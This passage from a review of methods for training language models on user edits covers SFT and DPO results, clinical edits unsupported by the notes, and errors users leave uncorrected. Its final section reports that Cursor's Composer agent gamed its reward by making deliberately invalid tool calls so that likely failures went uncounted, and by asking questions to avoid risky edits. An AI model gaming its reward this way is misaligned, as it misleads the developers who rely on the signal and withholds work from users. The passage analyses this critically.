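Annotators in these studies often had to keep editing until the text was acceptable, whereas a user can stop as soon as the draft is good enough to send. Users' edits are therefore likely to be less complete than those of paid annotators, which affects which training method works. Misra and colleagues analyse the choice of method under their balance equation, the assumption that justifies training on edit pairs with DPO.

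The equation also bears on how close SFT can bring a model to the ideal. Suppose that users turn any draft into the best text with probability at least γ. Misra and colleagues prove that one round of editing then removes at least a fraction γ of the distance between the model's outputs and the ideal model's. The distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models give to any set of texts. If it starts at 0.5 and γ is 0.2, the edited texts may still be 0.4 away from the ideal. SFT learns to reproduce the edited texts, so more data will bring the model closer to them but not necessarily closer to the ideal. SFT therefore works well with edits from thorough users, who have a high γ.

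The guarantee for DPO depends on coverage, meaning that the pairs in the log must resemble the choices that matter for the trained model. It does not depend on γ, because DPO uses only the direction of each change. RL on edit cost does best when the old drafts include many texts that the ideal model would write and when the edit cost is easy to predict. Its guarantee does not use the balance equation, which is an advantage because the equation is hard to satisfy. Misra and colleagues give only one worked example, a user who writes the best text with probability γ and otherwise picks a text at random regardless of the draft, which is not how real users edit.

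They tested SFT and DPO, but not RL, on the email and summary tasks from PRELUDE. The training data came from two simulated users, both played by Qwen 3 32B. The strong user edited each draft to meet every part of a preference. The weak user picked some parts at random and ignored the rest, as someone making only a few changes might. They collected 20,000 edits to summaries and 10,000 to emails from each user and trained Llama 3.1 8B on them. In every test, the strong user edited 200 new drafts. The table gives the average edit distance divided by the length of the draft, so lower is better. The value can exceed 1 if the user adds a lot of text.

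| Method | Summaries, strong user's edits | Summaries, weak user's edits | Emails, strong user's edits | Emails, weak user's edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.946 | 0.945 | 0.511 | 0.492 |
| SFT | 0.538 | 0.930 | 0.416 | 0.454 |
| DPO | 1.079 | 0.827 | 0.337 | 0.337 |
| SFT and DPO combined | 0.209 | 0.359 | 0.344 | 0.486 |
| Choosing among the three trained models | 0.277 | 0.440 | 0.420 | 0.374 |

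SFT behaved as the theory predicts. On summaries, it reduced editing by 43% when it learned from the strong user's thorough edits and by almost nothing when it learned from the weak user's partial ones. DPO gave the best results on emails with both users. On summaries, it was worse than no training with the strong user's edits and did better with the weak user's, which the theory does not explain. This may be partly because models trained with DPO tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit. The researchers cut off the repetitions before the test, but a model has probably stopped writing a useful summary by the time it starts repeating itself.

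Adding the SFT and DPO objectives reduced the editing of summaries by 78% with the strong user and 62% with the weak one. On emails with the weak user, the combination barely reduced editing, although DPO alone did well. Misra and colleagues suspect the weight they gave SFT caused this. They chose that weight based on how well the model predicted held-out edits, which may not match how much editing its drafts require.

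The last row of the table is a bandit algorithm that learns, while in use, which trained model to rely on. For each request, it favours the model whose drafts have needed the least editing so far, with a bonus for models it has rarely tried. Misra and colleagues summarize each method by its largest gap, across all settings, to the best method in that setting. The bandit scores 0.159 and the combined objective 0.161, a negligible difference given the variation between runs. The averages in the table would give 0.084 and 0.150, a clearer lead for the bandit. The published figures may differ because they take the worst case within each run before averaging. The two methods ranked the same when a different language model simulated the user in the test.

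However, changing the simulated user is a weak check. Jeong and colleagues object that the simulated edits in Gao and colleagues' setting, which Misra and colleagues adopted, are not based on any information about how real people edit.

### Training on real edits

Translation offers some of the missing evidence, because companies have long paid people to correct machine translations before publication. In *Post-edits Are Preferences Too*, Berger, Exel and colleagues (2024) used a method closely related to DPO to train a language model on 7,000 German and 9,290 Russian translations with human corrections. They scored the results with automatic measures of translation quality. On one of these measures, the scores out of 100 were:

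| Training | German | Russian |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.8 | 65.1 |
| SFT | 97.0 | 93.6 |
| Preference training | 97.2 | 72.9 |
| SFT, then preference training | 97.5 | 94.4 |

Preference training alone was enough for German, which the model already translated well. In Russian, the untrained model often translated the instructions instead of the text. Berger and colleagues explain that preference training changes the relative probability of two texts, so both can remain very unlikely if they started that way. SFT first makes the corrected translations likely, and preference training then steers the model away from the errors. That would also explain why the combined objective succeeded on Misra and colleagues' summaries.

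Berger and colleagues call corrections reliable preferences "by construction", since the editor writes the second text to improve on the first. This is slightly overstated, because the unnecessary rewriting that Kreutzer and colleagues observed produces pairs in which neither text is clearly better.

Corrections can also go out of date. In *StalePO*, Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues (2026) tried to use professional corrections of translations by Amazon's older systems to improve a newer model with 120 billion parameters. The newer model already translated better than most of the corrected texts, which kept traces of the old drafts, but the corrections still showed the company's preferred style. DPO barely changed the share of translations into Hindi that passed all seven quality checks, while SFT raised it by 1.8 percentage points.

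Their own method uses the corrections to guide how the model's translations should change, rather than as text to imitate. It tends to make both the old draft and its corrected version less likely, but the draft more so, and it penalizes the model for becoming less likely to write its own current translation. A further term limits how far the model's predictions shift at each token. With all three parts, the share of Hindi translations that passed every check rose by 14.9 percentage points when a language model judged them and by 13.8 when professional translators did, although accuracy got slightly worse. For Turkish, where the researchers had not selected the corrections for style, the gain was 4.6 points with the language model as judge. Dhaipule and colleagues reused old corrections because paying for new ones every time the model changes would be prohibitively expensive.

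## What goes wrong when edits from real use become training signals?

Professional translators correct a draft against a source text that the model has also read, so the model could in principle have made the same corrections. Many other users know things the model has never seen, for example because they examined a patient or attended a meeting. They are also busy, and often correct only what bothers them most. If a developer trains on their edits unchanged, the model will learn some things it should not.

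### Edits the model could not have made

Suppose a model summarizes a hospital stay from the patient's notes, which record only that the patient has a fever and that a nurse took blood. The model writes "Blood results are pending." The doctor, who has since seen the results on another screen, changes this to "White cell count was 14.2." The edit improves the summary but makes a bad training target, because SFT would raise the probability of "14.2" in a context that doesn't contain that number.

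If doctors make this kind of edit for many patients, the values v that they enter in similar contexts follow some distribution p(v | x). The SFT objective is highest when the model reproduces that distribution, π(v | x) = p(v | x). A perfectly trained model would therefore add a white cell count about as often as the doctors did, but it would make up a plausible number typical of feverish patients. DPO doesn't prevent this, because the balance equation that justifies it also relates users' edits to an ideal model that sees only x.

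Jeong and colleagues used their 30,000 patient encounters to estimate how common ungrounded edits are among real clinicians. A language model flagged 57% of the notes as containing at least one. One of the researchers checked a random 20 of the flagged notes and confirmed 80% of them, which gives an estimate of 45.6% of all notes. Because so few notes were checked, the 95% interval is wide, from about 33% to 52%. The estimate also leaves out any ungrounded edits that the language model missed.

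Jeong and colleagues classify each atomic edit in three ways:

| Distinction | Question | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical or non-clinical | Does the edit change medical content, or only wording and layout? | "antibiotics" becomes "vancomycin"; prose becomes bullet points |
| Grounded or ungrounded | Does the model's context support the change? | adding a drug named in the notes; adding a lab value missing from them |
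| Global or personal | Would most clinicians make this edit? | correcting a diagnosis; shortening "year old" to "y.o." |

The second distinction applies only to clinical edits. An ungrounded edit may well be true.

GPT-5.5 labels the edits using the draft, the edited version and all of the patient's notes. A filter then undoes the unsuitable edits. In the example, the training target would again read "Blood results are pending", while the doctor's other corrections would stay. The basic filter undoes ungrounded edits, and a stricter one also undoes personal edits.

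Clinicians' edits in deployed products are not public, so the researchers tested the filter on partly synthetic data. They took 5,821 hospital admissions from MIMIC-III, a public database of patient records, and had three small open models draft a summary of each stay. GPT-5.5 then edited each draft to match the content and style of the clinician's original summary. The facts in the edits therefore came from real clinicians, but the user was simulated. The researchers then trained each model with SFT on the edited versions of its own drafts.

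The table shows two scores for two of the models. Agreement, measured by MEDCON from 0 to 1, is the overlap in medical terms between the model's summary and the clinician's. Accuracy, scored from 1 to 5, reflects whether the patient's notes support the model's summary.

| Training data | Gemma, agreement | Gemma, accuracy | Qwen, agreement | Qwen, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.229 | 2.32 | 0.253 | 3.39 |
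| Raw edits | 0.359 | 2.14 | 0.380 | 1.94 |
| Ungrounded edits undone, labels by GPT-5.5 | 0.355 | 3.16 | 0.371 | 3.32 |
| Ungrounded edits undone, labels by Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.357 | 2.68 | 0.373 | 2.85 |

Training on raw edits made the summaries more like the clinicians' but less accurate. A developer who measured only agreement with the clinicians would have seen a clear improvement. Undoing the edits that the notes didn't support kept nearly all of that improvement and restored most or all of the accuracy. Training on summaries that clinicians had written themselves also made the models less faithful to the notes. The cause is therefore information that the notes lack, which any human-written target can contain.

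Label quality matters a great deal. When Jeong and colleagues undid only some of the ungrounded edits, Qwen's accuracy rose from 1.94 with none undone to 2.40 with half, 2.72 with three quarters and 3.32 with all of them. They rightly take this as a sign that filtering helps even if some labels are wrong, but undoing the last quarter of the edits raised accuracy more than undoing the first half, so a labeller that misses one ungrounded edit in four loses much of the benefit. GPT-5.5's groundedness labels agreed with clinicians' judgements in 75% to 80% of cases.

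Nurse practitioners also compared summaries for ten admissions. In eight, they found the untrained model's summary better grounded than the one from the model trained on raw edits. After the basic filter, the trained model's summary was as good as or better than the untrained model's in nine cases, including six ties. After the stricter filter, that number fell to six. The stricter filter depends on distinguishing global from personal edits, and GPT-5.5 agreed with the experts on that distinction for 13 of 25 edits. The experts were unanimous on only 16 of the 25.

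The simulated edits are the weakest part of the experiment. They increased the average length of Qwen's drafts from 107 words to 305, and few busy clinicians would lengthen a summary that much. MIMIC-III may also lack some notes that the original clinicians had, so some edits may only appear ungrounded. Both problems could make raw edits look more harmful than they are in practice.

### Keeping preferences in their place

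A filter that undoes personal edits discards what a particular user most wants the model to learn. Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, propose a system called SLIFT that keeps such preferences but limits where they apply. SLIFT learns from what users write in reply to a chatbot's answer, and has not been tried on edits. It splits each reply into separate points and compares each point c with V(x), the set of all answers that fully satisfy the original request x:

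- If every answer in V(x) satisfies c, the point is a "Fix", such as the correction of a factual error.
- If only some answers in V(x) satisfy c, it is a "Spec", such as a wish for an analogy from cooking.
- If the point is ambiguous, conflicts with the request or asks for something else, it is "Null", and the model does not learn from it.

SLIFT trains two small add-ons for a frozen model. The Generalist learns from Fixes and changes how the model answers by default. The Specialist learns from Specs. It reads each request and the Generalist's answer, then either leaves the answer unchanged or outputs what to add.

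With feedback from simulated users, SLIFT raised Qwen3-8B's average score on new tasks from 49.2 to 55.9, while SFT and DPO lowered it slightly. Training the Generalist on both Fixes and Specs worked less well than using separate add-ons. On a second model, the combined training scored 51.1 and the separate add-ons scored 53.2.

Feedback from real users was much less useful than feedback from simulated users. Li and colleagues had a language model judge whether each reply was relevant, identified a problem, and was specific enough to act on. Feedback was fully usable by this standard in 97.0% of tasks with simulated users, but in only 50.4% of tasks with real users. Matching the two sets for type of task barely narrowed the gap. After training on real feedback, the second model scored almost four percentage points higher on an instruction-following test, but its win rate on new requests from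 the same source rose by only about one point. Other studies in this field that rely on simulated users may also report inflated results.

In the meeting summary example from the first section, SLIFT would probably treat the correction of a misread launch date as a Fix and the change to bullet points as a Spec. A new date that the user had heard by phone would conflict with the meeting notes and count as Null. But edits don't come with written feedback, so a model would first have to describe each one in words, as GPT-5.5 does for Jeong and colleagues. The Specialist receives the request and the answer but not the user's identity, so it could learn that meeting summaries often need bullet points, but not that Ana wants them and her manager does not.

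### Errors that nobody corrected

CIPHER, SFT and methods that minimize edit cost all assume that a user who changes nothing is satisfied. If a user leaves an error uncorrected, no filter can recover the missing correction.

In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) studied nine eye surgeons in India as they answered 144 common questions about cataract surgery. For each question, one surgeon wrote an answer from scratch, another edited a draft by GPT-4o, and a third told the model what to change. The surgeons who could edit directly changed only 34 of the 144 drafts. One of them said he edited only where he strongly disagreed. When a draft told patients they could wash their hair after one week, he left it because it was "not completely wrong", though he would have said two weeks. A training log would record the one-week advice as approved by him.

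Most of the unedited drafts were probably fine. Other doctors, who did not know how each answer was written, rated the answers based on drafts as more accurate, more complete and safer than those written from scratch. Still, some of the answers based on drafts were rated harmful.

Even a little carelessness by users can leave many undetected errors in a log. Suppose 30 of every 100 drafts contain an error, and users correct half of those and leave every correct draft alone. Of the 85 unedited drafts, 15 (about 18%) contain an error, yet each has an edit cost of zero, the same as a correct draft. DPO ignores unedited drafts, so it gets no training signal from these errors.

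The drafts also made the surgeons' answers longer. Answers written from scratch averaged 90 characters, while answers based on an editable draft averaged 335. Deletions were the most common edit, but the edited drafts still averaged 264 characters. One surgeon said that in person he would answer a question about swimming with a plain "no". A model trained on the edited drafts would learn to write answers about three times as long as those surgeons write from scratch.

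How much people edit also depends on the setting. The surgeons left 76% of drafts unchanged, whereas the people who corrected translations for Kreutzer and colleagues changed nearly every sentence. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) reports that the number of edits experts make depends on whether they are told a person or an AI wrote the text. An edit count therefore partly reflects who users think wrote the text.

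The pattern can look different in hospitals. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in real pilots seldom used AI drafts of replies to patients, and that the drafts nearly always needed editing before they could be sent. This makes false approval rarer, but a clinician who ignores the draft and writes a new reply leaves no edit to learn from.

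According to *For the record*, a review of AI-written clinical notes, omissions may be particularly hard to catch because the reader has to notice something that isn't there. Edits will therefore probably teach a model more about what it should not have written than about what it left out.

The safest remedy is to treat an unedited draft as unlabelled and have someone check a sample. Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, built an automatic checker that could help choose the sample, although they designed it to protect patients rather than to clean training data. A language model reads the patient's message, the draft and up to five earlier replies by clinicians to similar messages. In a test on 100 messages, it found 58% of the specific errors that a physician had identified, compared with 29% without the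 earlier replies. More than half of its alarms were false. Many of the earlier replies may have started as AI drafts, so the checker could treat a fault that clinicians routinely leave in as normal practice.

### Models that learn to avoid correction

A model that trains on users' reactions can also raise its score by giving them less to react to. The best evidence comes from Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor and trains its models on the behaviour of real programmers. Its Tab model suggests the next change as a programmer types. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, illustrate the training with a simple reward: 0.75 for a suggestion that the programmer accepts, −0.25 for one that the programmer rejects and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for a suggestion is

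0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

The model should therefore show nothing when p is below 25%. The real reward also accounts for the suggestion's size and later suggestions. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and most of the improvement came from suggestions the model no longer made.

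Programmers want this from autocomplete, but not from an agent asked to do a job. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how Cursor applied a similar method to Composer, its coding agent. Cursor releases a version, converts users' responses into rewards, updates the model's weights, and tests the result before releasing it, repeating the cycle as often as every five hours. In a comparison on live users, Composer 1.5's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

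Cursor's method scales well, but it scores whether code persists and discards what the user changed. If a programmer keeps a new function but corrects one condition in it, the score omits the correction, which shows exactly where the model went wrong. That information is the main advantage edits have over comparisons.

Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad scores. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model made an invalid tool call, meaning a malformed request to read a file or run a command. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, so those failures never counted. Cursor fixed this by scoring invalid calls as failures. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not lose points for code it had not written. Under Tab's simplified reward, for example, an edit with a 20% chance of success has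 an expected reward of −0.05, while a question has a reward of 0. The share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply if Cursor had not noticed the trend and changed the reward.

If users rarely add what is missing, a writing assistant trained to minimize edit distance could similarly learn to say less. In the eye surgeons' study, one answer to a patient's question about blood pressure tablets on the day of surgery was to follow the doctor's instructions carefully. This contains nothing false to correct, but it doesn't answer the question. Adding the missing advice would increase the edit distance, but the surgeons who edited drafts directly made only 14 additions, compared with 39 deletions and 27 substitutions.

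Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make such tricks easier to detect. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, whereas people with work to do notice that something is wrong, so each trick serves as a bug report. This argument is convincing when the tricks annoy people. But Cursor says that it caught the excess of questions by monitoring, and the company can track the share of responses with edits without any complaints from users.

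The argument is much weaker for faults that users do not notice. If a programmer overlooks a security hole and leaves the code in place, it counts as a success under the persistence measure, just as the hair-washing advice would count as approved. Unlike messages to patients, code can be run through automated tests, which can expose some errors that the reader missed. But Composer usually receives its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, so a bug that surfaces a month later comes too late to affect that reward.
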